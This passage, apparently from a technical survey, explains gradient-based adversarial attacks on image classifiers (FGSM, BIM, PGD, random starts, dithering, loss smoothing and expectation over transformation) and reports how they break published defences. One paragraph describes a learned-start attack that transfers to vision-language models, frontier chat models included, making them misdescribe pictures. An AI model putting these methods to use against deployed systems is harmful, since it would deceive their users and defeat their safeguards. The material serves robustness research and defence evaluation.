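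Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give exact figures for undefended Inception v3 models:

| Budget in brightness levels | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under BIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (clean) | 76.8% | 78.3% |
| 2 | 40.7% | 31.4% |
| 4 | 39.0% | 28.1% |
| 8 | 37.9% | 26.4% |
| 16 | 36.7% | 25.9% |

The clean accuracies in the two columns differ slightly because the columns come from models with different amounts of training. BIM's advantage of 9 to 12 percentage points is much larger than that difference.

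BIM was still far from the worst case. The same paper reports a targeted variant that uses the same steps to raise the probability of the model's least likely class. At a budget of 16 levels, it cut accuracy to 0.7%. Rounding may explain BIM's weaker result. If the model's probability for the true class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the computed gradient of the cross-entropy is zero and BIM doesn't move. The targeted variant doesn't have this problem, because the probability of its target class is then close to zero.

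The difference between one-step and iterative attacks was greatest for a model that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step targeted examples. At 16 levels, it classified 73.9% of pictures correctly under the one-step attack used in training, but only 23.2% under BIM and 1.5% under the iterative targeted attack. An undefended model scored 25.9% under BIM, so the training gave no protection against BIM.

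BIM's perturbations are also more fragile than FGSM's. In the paper that introduced BIM, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial pictures, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs, using 102 randomly chosen pictures for each attack. At a budget of 16 levels, accuracy on the original files was 36.3% under FGSM and 28.4% under BIM, but on the photographs it was 36.4% under FGSM and 49.0% under BIM. Printing and photographing undid 12.5% of the successful FGSM examples and 40.4% of the successful BIM examples. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which this process is more likely to destroy.

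### Transfer to other models

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* also reports that BIM examples transfer less well to other models than FGSM examples do. The experiment used two copies of Inception v3 with different random initial weights, a third with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4. Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial examples from 1,000 pictures on one network, kept those that fooled it, and tested them on the others. At a budget of 16 levels, 47% to 59% of the FGSM examples fooled the second network, depending on the pair, compared with 30% to 46% of the BIM examples. The researchers suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the weights of the source network, and concluded that one-step attacks are best against unknown models.

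That conclusion depends on the measure. BIM fools its source network more often, so more of its examples pass the selection. When Kurakin and colleagues tested all the examples without selection, the average error rate over the twelve pairs was about 51% for FGSM and 46% for BIM. The two attacks had nearly equal error rates between the two copies of Inception v3. These rates also include pictures that the second network would have misclassified without any attack, which makes the attacks look more alike. The gap was wider when only pictures whose true class was missing from the network's five highest-ranked classes counted as errors. By that measure, the error rates from one copy of Inception v3 to the other were 28% for FGSM and 17% for BIM.

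*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) explains the overfitting theoretically. It proves that multi-step perturbations have stronger interactions than one-step perturbations with the same total step size, meaning that more of their effect depends on several pixels changing together. The link from interactions to poor transfer is the paper's hypothesis and is not proved.

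Later results show that iterative attacks can transfer well. *Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* (2020) reports that transfer is rather easy if the attacker runs a multi-step attack on several models at once. Tao and colleagues ran ten-step attacks on ResNet-34, an ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 8/255, and tested the resulting examples on DenseNet-121. I-FGSM fooled DenseNet-121 on 24.9% of pictures. MI-FGSM, which takes the sign of a running sum of past gradients instead of the latest gradient, reached 47.2%. NCS, a more elaborate attack, reached 80.2% but took about 14 times as long as I-FGSM. All three attacks used ten steps, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine how well an attack transfers.

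### Is the sign needed?

The sign step exactly solves the linearised problem for a single small step under an l_infinity limit. But the budget applies only to the total perturbation, so the attacker can choose the individual steps differently. Taking the sign discards the size of each gradient entry, so a pixel that barely affects the loss changes as much as one that affects it strongly.

In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether PGD needs the sign function. Their first variant adds α times the raw gradient at each step and then clips the perturbation. Their second, raw gradient descent (RGD), also keeps an unclipped copy of the perturbation. It computes each gradient at the clipped perturbation but adds the step to the unclipped copy. For example, if a pixel's unclipped perturbation is 3ε and the next step is −0.5ε, the unclipped value becomes 2.5ε and the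 clipped value stays at ε. With ordinary clipping, the pixel's perturbation would move from ε to 0.5ε.

They ran seven steps of each attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Share of pixel values at the edge of the budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD with sign steps | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| PGD with raw gradients | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| RGD | 42.88% | 70.6% |

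With ordinary clipping, raw gradients did worse than signs, but with the unclipped copy they did slightly better. This pattern mostly held in a larger comparison of 19 combinations of model and budget on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. RGD matched or beat sign steps in all 19, but its lead exceeded one percentage point in only one. Raw gradients with ordinary clipping beat sign steps in four. In a separate test with 5, 10 and 20 steps, the gap between RGD and PGD shrank as the number of steps grew.

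Yang and colleagues explain the success of sign steps with a theorem about networks with one hidden layer. The theorem puts an upper limit on the gain from a step, and this limit grows with how far the perturbation moves. It therefore shows that a small move can't gain much, but not that a large move gains more.

Sign steps are also easier to tune because they ignore the scale of the gradient. In these tests, a step size between 0.2ε and 2ε was enough for PGD. For raw gradients, Yang and colleagues had to search step sizes from 1 to 30,000 and beyond, because input gradients are often tiny.

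RGD made a larger difference to transfer. With ten steps and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, examples made on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled an undefended DenseNet-121 in 79.7% of cases with RGD, 65.7% with sign steps and 43.1% with raw gradients and ordinary clipping.

Tao and colleagues describe the sign step as an ordinary gradient step with a separate step size for each pixel. The sign of a nonzero gradient entry g_i equals g_i/|g_i|, so

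α sign(g_i) = (α/|g_i|) g_i.

PGD is therefore a projected gradient method in which pixel i has step size α/|g_i|. This step size depends only on the current gradient and grows without limit as g_i approaches zero, so the pixel's steps don't shrink near a peak. Such an attack may fail to converge even on a concave loss, where every local maximum is a global maximum.

Their alternative replaces |g_i| with the root mean square of all the gradients computed so far for that pixel, and divides α by the square root of the step number. The result is AdaGrad, a method also used to train models. Suppose a pixel's first three gradients are 1, 1 and −0.1. On the third step, a sign attack moves the pixel back by the full α. AdaGrad divides −0.1 by √((1 + 1 + 0.01)/3) ≈ 0.82 and then by √3, so the pixel moves back by only 0.07α.

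Tao and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, again with ResNet-34 as the source, ten steps and a budget of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of pictures on which each attack fooled the model. Swin-T is a transformer, unlike the other two networks. The last column is the Fréchet Inception distance, which measures how much the attacked pictures differ statistically from the clean ones.

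| Attack | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | Swin-T | Fréchet distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 98.7 | 20.6 | 12.2 | 12.99 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 24.9 | 13.5 | 11.72 |
| AdaGrad | 99.8 | 28.4 | 14.4 | 13.47 |

All three attacks have success rates close to 100% on the source model, so the test hardly separates them. AdaGrad transfers better, but its lead over I-FGSM is 3.5 points on DenseNet-121 and less than one point on Swin-T. Tao and colleagues write that AdaGrad's perturbations are less noticeable than PGD's, but they are slightly more noticeable by the Fréchet distance.

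Using past gradients seems to matter more than dropping the sign. RGD and AdaGrad both use past gradients, while raw gradients with ordinary clipping usually did worse than signs. MI-FGSM keeps the sign and also uses past gradients, and it fooled DenseNet-121 47.2% of the time, compared with 28.4% for AdaGrad. Its perturbations were also more noticeable, with a Fréchet distance of 30.3.

Tao and colleagues also combine momentum with adaptive step sizes in an attack called AdaMI, which they prove converges to the maximum loss if the loss is concave within the budget. They argue that this assumption is reasonable because the budget is small, but Mehouachi and Jabari's plots show a roughly convex loss for at least some adversarially trained models. Also, the proof covers the average of all the points the attack visits, whereas AdaMI returns the last one.

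## Noise at the start

BIM computes its first gradient at the clean input x. The attacker can instead draw a random perturbation r within the budget and compute the first gradient at x + r. Researchers use the term "random start" both when the attacker discards r after computing this gradient and when the attacker keeps r in the perturbation.

### Evaluation noise and retained noise

Balda and colleagues derive the first procedure by linearising the loss around x + r instead of x:

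L(x + η) ≈ L(x + r) + (η − r)·g, where g = ∇L(x + r).

The terms L(x + r) and r·g don't depend on η, so the attacker still maximises η·g subject to ‖η‖_p ≤ ε. The same closed formula applies, with the new gradient in place of the old one. This is evaluation noise, which affects only the direction of the step.

With retained noise, the search itself begins at x + r. The attacker adds the step to r and projects the result back into the budget. For a single sign step under the l_infinity-norm, the two procedures compare as follows:

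| | Evaluation noise | Retained noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random point | x + r | x + r |
| Gradient | g = ∇L(x + r) | g = ∇L(x + r) |
| Perturbation | η = ε sign(g) | η = Clip(r + α sign(g)) |

Clip restricts every entry to the range from −ε to ε. If α is 2ε, both columns give the same perturbation, because a step of 2ε is enough to move an entry from any starting value to the limit. If α is smaller, some of the noise remains in the perturbation.

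The procedures also differ in how far the attacker extrapolates from the point where it computes the gradient. If β is the smoothness constant of the loss, the linear approximation around x + r has an error of at most β‖η − r‖_p²/2. With evaluation noise, η can lie 2ε away from r, so the bound is 2βε², four times the bound for FGSM. With retained noise, the step has length at most α, so the bound is βα²/2. Evaluation noise therefore helps only if the gradient at the random point is better by enough to make up for the longer distance. Balda and colleagues let the attacker choose a noise radius smaller than ε, which shortens that distance.

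The scheme adds noise only to the input at which it computes the gradient. It represents PGD as the case with noise of size ε before the first gradient and none afterwards, but in the attack that Mądry and colleagues ran, the initial noise stays in the perturbation.

### Misleading gradients near the data

One reason to add noise is that the gradient at the clean input can poorly predict the loss a short distance away. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found this in models trained on one-step attacks. Such training minimizes the loss on the examples that the attack produces. A model can reach a low loss by resisting perturbations, or by having gradients that lead the attack to harmless ones.

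One study examined the Inception v3 model that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step targeted examples. The model resisted the one-step attack but not BIM. On 1,000 test images, the study compared the one-step attack with an iterative attack, using the loss the iterative attack reached as a stand-in for the unknown maximum.

| Measurement | Undefended Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks |
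| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss under the one-step attack, relative to the iterative attack | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average norm of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

(The paper describes the first row as getting "within 19%" of the optimum, but it treats a lower figure as a worse attack, so the figure must be a share.)

The last row shows that the trained model's gradients are longer than the undefended model's, whereas they would be shorter if its loss were simply flat around the data. Plots of the loss showed sharp curvature close to the clean picture, so the slope there was a poor guide to the loss further out. Tramèr and colleagues also searched around each of 500 correctly classified pictures for successful perturbations aligned with the gradient. With a budget of ten brightness levels or more, they found none for about 80% of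 the pictures.

The curvature seems to come from training a model on its own one-step examples. Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training examples from other, fixed models, whose gradients the new model could not influence. The 7% in the table then rose to 13% or 18%, depending on which fixed models they used.

### A random step before FGSM

To get away from the curved region, Tramèr and colleagues put a small random step before the gradient step. Their attack, R+FGSM, first moves every pixel up or down by α at random and then spends the rest of the budget on a sign step:

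x' = x + α sign(z), where the entries of z are independent standard normal numbers,

x_adv = x' + (ε − α) sign(∇L(x')).

The attack retains the initial noise in its final perturbation and needs only one gradient. The perturbation doesn't need clipping to the budget, because the sizes of the noise step and the gradient step add up to at most ε.

Tramèr and colleagues used α = ε/2. For about half of the pixels, the random step and the gradient step have the same sign, and the pixel moves by the full ε. For the others, the two steps cancel and the pixel returns to its clean value. R+FGSM therefore changes about half of the pixels, and it would increase a linear loss half as much as FGSM does.

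It was still the stronger attack on all five ImageNet models tested. The table gives error rates on 10,000 pictures with a budget of 16/256. All three attacks here aim at the model's least likely class, and the last column is for an attack that takes two gradient steps of ε/2 without noise.

| Model | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
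| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained on one-step attacks | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on one-step attacks | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The trained Inception v3 model misclassified 22.0% of clean pictures. The plain one-step attack raised its error rate by less than 5 percentage points, while the attack with the random step raised it by almost 43.

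Comparing the last two columns is the most direct test of the gradient at the clean input, since the two attacks differ only in their first step. A random first step worked better than a gradient step for the trained Inception v3, but worse for the other four models, including the trained Inception ResNet v2. A gradient worse than a random direction is therefore an extreme case, even among models trained on one-step attacks.

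Noise also helped against the undefended models, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues take this as a sign that the loss is generally less smooth near the data. Another possible reason is that R+FGSM changes the picture less and so overshoots less. Kurakin and colleagues' results are evidence against this, at least for Inception v3, because FGSM fooled slightly fewer pictures when they reduced its budget. But nobody in these experiments ran FGSM on a random half of the pixels, which would show whether the smaller change explains the gain.

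The results on MNIST were more mixed. Tramèr and colleagues trained five networks on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3. Four of them had higher error rates under R+FGSM than under FGSM, by 13, 13, 22 and 36 percentage points. The fifth network's error rate was 11.6% under FGSM and 11.1% under R+FGSM. It had the same design as the network with the 36-point increase, except that its first layer randomly dropped 20% of the input values during training. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that this variety in the inputs prevented the distortion. On the five undefended MNIST networks, the effect of adding noise ranged from a 1.6-point fall in the error rate to a 5-point rise.

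An attacker without access to the model has less reason to use the random step. On ImageNet, R+FGSM examples made on one model transferred to others at a much lower rate than plain one-step examples.

### Gradients that vanish

In some problems the gradient at the clean input is exactly zero, and the attacker can't start without noise. Balda and colleagues meet this case in regression, where a model f outputs a list of numbers instead of a class. The attacker wants to maximise the squared error,

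L(x + η) = ‖y − f(x + η)‖_2²,

where y is the correct output. Its gradient at the clean input is −2Jᵀ(y − f(x)), where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of every output value with respect to every input value.

Someone who attacks a network that colours grey photographs usually doesn't know the true colours y, so they may use the model's own output f(x) instead, assuming the model is roughly right. This makes y − f(x) zero at the clean input, so the gradient of the squared error is also zero. Since the squared error can't be negative, the attacker starts at a minimum of the function they want to maximise.

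A random perturbation r solves the problem. For small r, the output changes by about Jr, so the gradient at x + r is about 2JᵀJr. Multiplying a vector by JᵀJ stretches it most along the input direction to which the output is most sensitive. If the attacker repeatedly feeds the result back in, the vector turns towards that direction. This procedure is called power iteration. It works from almost any random start, because a random vector nearly always has some component in that direction.

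For the l_2-norm, that direction is also the best one for the attack if the output is roughly linear in the perturbation. Balda and colleagues show that the attacker could compute it from J, as an eigenvector of JᵀJ, but J is often too large to store. If the input and output are 680 × 480 colour pictures, J has almost a trillion entries. With noise, the attacker needs only ordinary gradients, which backpropagation provides without storing J.

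Evaluation noise is enough here, and it is needed only for the first gradient. After the first step, η is no longer zero, so the attacker has usually left the point where the gradient vanishes.

The gradient at η = 0 is also zero in classification when the attacker compares the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed inputs. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) looks for the perturbation that most changes a model's class probabilities, without using the true label. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. This divergence is smallest at η = 0, so its first derivative there is zero, and the method starts power iteration from a random unit vector. According to *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), a single iteration was enough for high performance on several benchmarks.

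An attack needs very little noise if the noise only has to move the input off the point where the gradient is zero. *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes a software library of attacks, gives the example of TRADES, a training method that also uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The TRADES attack starts with Gaussian noise scaled by 0.001.

The cross-entropy for the true label normally has a nonzero gradient at the clean input, so an attack that uses this loss can start without noise. The computed gradient is zero when the model is so confident that the computer rounds the true class's probability to 1. Adding noise does not reliably fix this, because the effects of random changes to thousands of pixels largely cancel out and the class scores barely move.

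### The definition of PGD

In optimisation, projected gradient descent is any method that alternates gradient steps with projection onto the allowed set, wherever it starts. BIM fits that description. Mądry and colleagues use the term in this broad sense when they introduce the update, but the attack they chose for training and testing starts from a random point, and most later papers mean that attack when they write PGD. For the l_infinity-norm, it works like this:

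1. Draw every entry of r independently and uniformly from the range −ε to ε, and set x_0 = x + r.
2. Compute x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α sign(∇L(x_t))), where Π projects onto the allowed inputs by clipping.
3. Repeat point 2 until T steps are complete, and return x_T.

(The formula in the original paper has the gradient at x instead of x_t. Taken literally, every step would go in the same direction, so this must be a misprint.)

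The random draw happens once, and every later step is deterministic. An attack called PGD may skip the draw, though. In the Torchattacks library, for example, users can run PGD with the random start turned off.

Mądry and colleagues used these settings:

| Data and use | Budget ε | Step size α | Steps T | Total step length αT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, training and testing | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.4, or 1.33ε |
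| CIFAR-10, training | 8 levels | 2 levels | 7 | 14 levels, or 1.75ε |
| CIFAR-10, hardest test | 8 levels | 2 levels | 20 | 40 levels, or 5ε |

The total step length matters more with a random start than with a clean one, because a pixel may have to travel up to 2ε to reach the edge of the budget, rather than just ε. With the MNIST settings, a third of the pixels start too far from the edge to reach it, even if all 40 gradients point the same way. On CIFAR-10, an eighth of the pixels start too far away with seven steps, and none do with 20.

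Longer attacks lowered accuracy further. On the adversarially trained MNIST model, accuracy fell from 93.2% with 40 steps to 91.8% with 100, and on the CIFAR-10 model from 50.0% with seven steps to 45.8% with 20. The extra steps also give the attack more chances to correct earlier steps, so the noise at the start explains at most part of the difference.

Later users often choose settings that make the total length of the steps ample. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study of networks that classify pictures of clothing, uses 20 steps of 0.25ε from a uniform random start. These steps total 5ε, as in Mądry and colleagues' hardest CIFAR-10 test.

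### What the noise leaves for the gradient steps

A uniform start is a large perturbation in its own right. The average square of a number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε is ε²/3, so with d pixel values the typical l_2-norm of r is

√(d/3) ε ≈ 0.58 √d ε.

FGSM moves to a corner of the allowed cube, changing every pixel by exactly ε, so its perturbation has l_2 norm √d ε. Before the attacker has computed any gradient, the random start is already about 58% as long. For a CIFAR-10 image, nearly every draw is within 3% of the typical length.

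Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, work out the typical length after one sign step of size α with clipping:

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)), for α between 0 and 2ε.

A similar calculation shows that the pixels end up, on average, α − α²/(4ε) from their clean values in the direction of the gradient's sign. Dividing this by ε gives the share of FGSM's gain that the attacker would get if the loss were linear.

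| Step size α | Pixels at the favourable edge | l_2 length relative to a corner | Gain relative to FGSM on a linear loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.25ε | 12.5% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 0.5ε | 25% | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| ε | 50% | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 1.25ε | 62.5% | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 2ε | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The noise alone gives the attacker no gain on average, because it pushes as many pixels the wrong way as the right way. With a step of ε, the attacker loses a quarter of the linear gain, since half of the pixels start on the wrong side of their original values and don't reach the favourable edge. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that a perturbation with a smaller l_2-norm has the compensating advantage of a smaller linear approximation error, so the gradient predicts its effect more accurately. They use this to explain what noise does in one-step training.

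These figures depend on the noise distribution. R+FGSM's random signs with α = ε/2 give a perturbation half as long as one at a corner, and slightly shorter than uniform noise. For an l_2 budget, a uniform draw from the allowed ball lies almost on its surface, because nearly all of a ball's volume is there in thousands of dimensions. The draw is also nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so if the attacker then takes a step of length ε along the gradient and rescales the result to length ε, the perturbation reaches only about 0.71ε in the gradient's direction.

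Most of this loss disappears over many steps. If the gradient signs stay the same from step to step, the table also applies to several steps, with αT in place of α. Under that assumption, the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, which total 1.75ε, would recover about 98% of the full linear gain, and their 40 steps on MNIST would recover about 89%.

Yang and colleagues tracked a seven-step PGD attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. After the first step, 31.7% of the pixel values were at the edge of the budget and the model classified 65.5% of the pictures correctly. After the third, the figures were 74.5% and 46.7%. A single random start made practically no difference to the attack's strength on this model, whose final accuracy was 43.2% from a random start and 43.27% from the clean picture.

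The starting noise can still affect which local maximum the attack reaches. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random points around the same picture. The final losses were similar, but the final perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another and about as far apart as two random points in the cube would be. If the gradient had the same signs throughout the budget, sufficiently long runs would all have ended at the same corner. The signs must therefore vary within the budget.

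### Starts that carry information

Starting points that are far apart in pixel values may still produce similar model outputs. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) cites earlier work suggesting that random starts can have nearly identical outputs, so that repeated attacks give similar results. Output-diversified initialisation counters this by using the first few PGD steps to push the model's class scores in a random direction before maximising the loss. This randomises the outputs but requires a few extra gradient computations.

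Attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, still usually begin from a random start in 2026. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned start instead. The attacker wants a model to describe one picture as if it showed another but has no access to that model's weights, so the attacker computes gradients on several open image encoders and relies on the perturbation transferring to the target model. A network called SPARK, trained on 50,400 pairs of pictures, produces a perturbation in four passes, and existing gradient attacks then start from it.

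The strongest of these attacks succeeded in 63.4% of cases with 50 gradient steps from SPARK's perturbation, and in 61.6% with 300 steps from a random start. When both starts were followed by 300 steps, SPARK raised the success rates of three attacks by 7.4, 11.4 and 15.3 percentage points, averaged over six open models. On three frontier models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, it raised the success rate of the strongest version of one attack by 4.4 points. SPARK itself starts from uniform noise between −ε and ε, and its four passes turn that noise into a perturbation suited to the two pictures.

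## Noise at every step

The general procedure of Balda and colleagues allows fresh noise at every iteration, not just before the first. At each step, the attacker draws a random vector ξ, computes the gradient at x + η + ξ and then discards ξ, so ξ is evaluation noise. Balda and colleagues list dithering as a feature of their attack but don't compare results with and without it.

### The smoothed loss

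The average of the noisy gradients is the exact gradient of a different function. This is the smoothed loss, which replaces the loss at a point u with its average over a cloud of points around u:

L̄(u) = E[L(u + ξ)],

where E is the average over the noise. Differentiation and averaging can change places, so

∇L̄(u) = E[∇L(u + ξ)].

This also holds for ReLU networks, because a random point almost never lies exactly on a kink. A gradient from a single draw is therefore an unbiased estimate of ∇L̄: it is right on average but can be far off in any one case. Averaging m independent draws reduces the typical error by a factor of √m, so sixteen draws cut it to a quarter but require sixteen gradient computations.

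Suppose the loss depends on one pixel as L(η) = η + 0.001 sin(2000η). It rises steadily apart from a tiny ripple with crests less than one brightness level apart. But the slope is 1 + 2cos(2000η), which varies between −1 and 3 and is negative over a third of each cycle. An attack with very short steps gets stuck at the first crest, at η ≈ 0.001, although a budget of 8/255 would allow a gain of about 0.03.

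Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.001 shrinks the ripple by a factor of exp(−(2000σ)²/2) ≈ 0.14. The smoothed slope stays between 0.73 and 1.27, so an attacker who averages many draws reaches the edge of the budget. A single draw per step gives the wrong sign at most 41% of the time here, so the pixel still drifts upwards, but more slowly.

Smoothing turns the quadratic loss η − 50η² of the earlier sections into η − 50η² − 50σ², which has the same slope as the original loss at every η.

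### Dithering and the sign

The word "dithering" comes from signal processing. A quantiser rounds a continuous signal to a few levels and loses detail smaller than the gap between them. If an engineer adds random noise to the signal before quantising it, the output jumps between levels, and its average follows the input.

The sign function is a one-bit quantiser, since its output is either +1 or −1. Suppose we add noise, uniform between −a and a, to its input u. For u = 0.3a, the output is +1 in 65% of cases and −1 in 35%, so its average is 0.3. In general, the average is u/a for u between −a and a. Without noise, the output would be +1 for every positive u.

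In a sign attack, the quantiser acts on the gradient, but the attacker adds the noise to the picture. If the loss is locally quadratic, the gradient at the noisy point is g + Hξ, where g is the gradient without noise, ξ is the noise, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The noise changes the step from sign(g) to sign(g + Hξ). A pixel's step changes direction only if its entry of Hξ has the opposite sign to its gradient and a larger magnitude, so the noise mostly affects pixels whose gradients are small relative to the curvature. If the loss is locally linear, H is zero and the noise has no effect.

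If the noise ξ is Gaussian and independent across pixels, with standard deviation σ, then the i-th entry of Hξ has standard deviation σ‖H_i‖_2, where H_i is the i-th row of H. We reuse the gradient (3, −1, 0.5) and assume that this standard deviation is 1 for all three pixels.

| Gradient entry | Chance that noise flips the sign | Average move, as a share of a full step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
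| −1 | 16% | −0.68 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.38 |

Over many steps, small gradient entries produce small moves, and large entries produce nearly full ones. This is useful in audio, where the output should follow the input, but it is a disadvantage for an attacker with an l_infinity budget as long as g predicts changes in the loss well, because the plain sign step already solves the linearised problem exactly. In this example, the average gain per unit of step length falls from 4.5 to 3.87.

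### What noise costs on a smooth loss

The cost has a simple upper bound. Let β be the smoothness constant of the loss, and let the noise have an l_p-norm of at most r. The attacker needs the gradient g at the current point but computes ĝ at the noisy one, and the two differ by at most βr in the dual norm. The step s, of size ε/T, is the best one for ĝ. By Hölder's inequality,

s·g ≥ s·ĝ − (ε/T)βr = (ε/T)(‖ĝ‖_q − βr) ≥ (ε/T)(‖g‖_q − 2βr).

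The last part holds because ‖ĝ‖_q is at least ‖g‖_q − βr. Each step therefore loses at most 2βrε/T, and the whole attack loses at most 2βεr. With the error of the noise-free attack included, the guarantee becomes

L(x + η) ≥ L(x) + (ε/T)(‖g_1‖_q + … + ‖g_T‖_q) − βε²/(2T) − 2βεr.

More steps shrink the third term but not the last one. In a ten-step attack, noise of only ε/40 makes the two terms equal. If the attacker adds noise only in the first step, that noise contributes at most 2βεr/T.

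Noise cannot offset this drawback by increasing the first-order gain, because the noise-free step already maximises the gain on the linearised loss. On a smooth loss, noise can help only by putting the attack on a path that happens to lead to a higher peak.

The case is different if the gradient changes so much within the distance r that βr is comparable to ‖g‖_q. In the ripple example, β is 4,000, so noise of size 0.001 gives βr = 4, which is more than the steepest slope. The bound for a ten-step attack guarantees nothing in that example even without noise, and smoothing helps.

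Averaging also reduces how much the noise weakens the attack's guarantee. If the noise has mean zero, its first-order effects cancel, and L̄ differs from L by at most βr²/2 at any point. An attacker who follows the exact gradient of L̄ has the noise-free guarantee for L̄, and the guarantee for L is weaker by at most βr². For r = ε/4, this bound is βε²/16, compared with βε²/2 for single draws.

### Defences with rough losses

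Some defences resist gradient attacks mainly because they make the loss rough. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) attacked six of these defences with WT-PGD. This version of PGD averages the gradient over 16 noisy copies of the current picture at every step. The name refers to the Weierstrass transform, which smooths a function with Gaussian noise.

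Two of the six defences, k-WTA and Anti-Adversaries, are deterministic. k-WTA replaces the ReLU units with a discontinuous function, and Anti-Adversaries puts an extra layer in front of the model. The table gives their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | WT-PGD, 10 steps | WT-PGD, 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-WTA | 58.0% | 48.2% | 33.1% | 30.7% |
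| Anti-Adversaries | 63.2% | 43.6% | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Gradients per picture | 10 | 100 | 160 | 1,600 |

Eustratiadis and colleagues compare attacks with the same number of steps, which favours WT-PGD because each of its steps computes 16 gradients. The two middle columns give a fairer comparison. For k-WTA, ten smoothed steps still beat a hundred plain ones by 15 percentage points, so the smoothing itself helps. For Anti-Adversaries, the two attacks are equally strong, so the extra computation may explain WT-PGD's whole advantage at ten steps.

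The best standard deviation for the noise was about 0.05 on normalised images. Too little noise left the roughness in place, and too much moved the samples so far from the current point that their gradients were no longer informative about it.

Eustratiadis and colleagues also plotted the loss for the nine CIFAR-10 defences that then scored highest on RobustBench, as examples of smooth surfaces, but didn't report attacks on these models. Their experiments therefore support the claim that smoothing helps on rough losses, but don't show whether it is useless on smooth ones.

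### Averaging over a defence's own randomness

The other four defences in that study add random noise inside the network whenever it classifies a picture, so the same picture has a different gradient each time, even if the attacker adds no noise. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked such defences with expectation over transformation (EOT) in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attacker computes the gradient several times, with a fresh draw of the defence's randomness each time, and follows the average.

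Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages gradients over random draws, like the gradient estimate for the smoothed loss. Noise that the attacker adds to the picture replaces the model's loss with a smoother one. EOT instead averages over the defence's randomness, which is part of the model under attack, so it estimates the gradient of the loss that the attacker wants to raise.

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on defences from a 2018 machine learning conference. One of them, stochastic activation pruning, randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero. Its developers had tested it only against a single gradient step. When the attack took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each, the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031.

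Another defence randomly resizes each ImageNet picture and pads it with zeros. Its developers attacked it with a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at every step and reduced accuracy to zero.

Passing an EOT test doesn't rule out a rough loss. *Learn2Perturb* (2020) presents a defence that learns how much noise to add in each layer. It concludes from an EOT test with 80 draws per step that the defence doesn't obscure its gradients. Eustratiadis and colleagues later retrained this defence and attacked it using ten steps per attack. Its accuracy was 58.9% under plain PGD, 54.4% with 16 draws of the defence's randomness, 55.0% with 16 noisy copies of the picture, and 47.2% with both.

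For all four random defences, either kind of averaging alone gave nearly the same result, and the combination was clearly stronger. But the combination used 16 × 16 = 256 gradients per step. Eustratiadis and colleagues point out that even 32 draws of one kind didn't match it, though 32 draws take only an eighth of the computation.

An attacker sometimes doesn't need to average gradients within each step, because a long attack samples new randomness at every step and partly averages it out across steps. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that EOT, which averages within each step, was no stronger than standard PGD against its defence.

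Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found that plain PGD worked against one ensemble that picks one of three models at random for each computation, but was much weaker against another. It cut the accuracy of an ensemble of three undefended ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 to 2%, since perturbations for one model also fooled the others. When the three models had different architectures and were each adversarially trained at a budget of 2/255, accuracy under PGD was 64%. A version of AutoAttack with averaged gradients lowered it to 29%, although that version also included an attack that uses no gradients.

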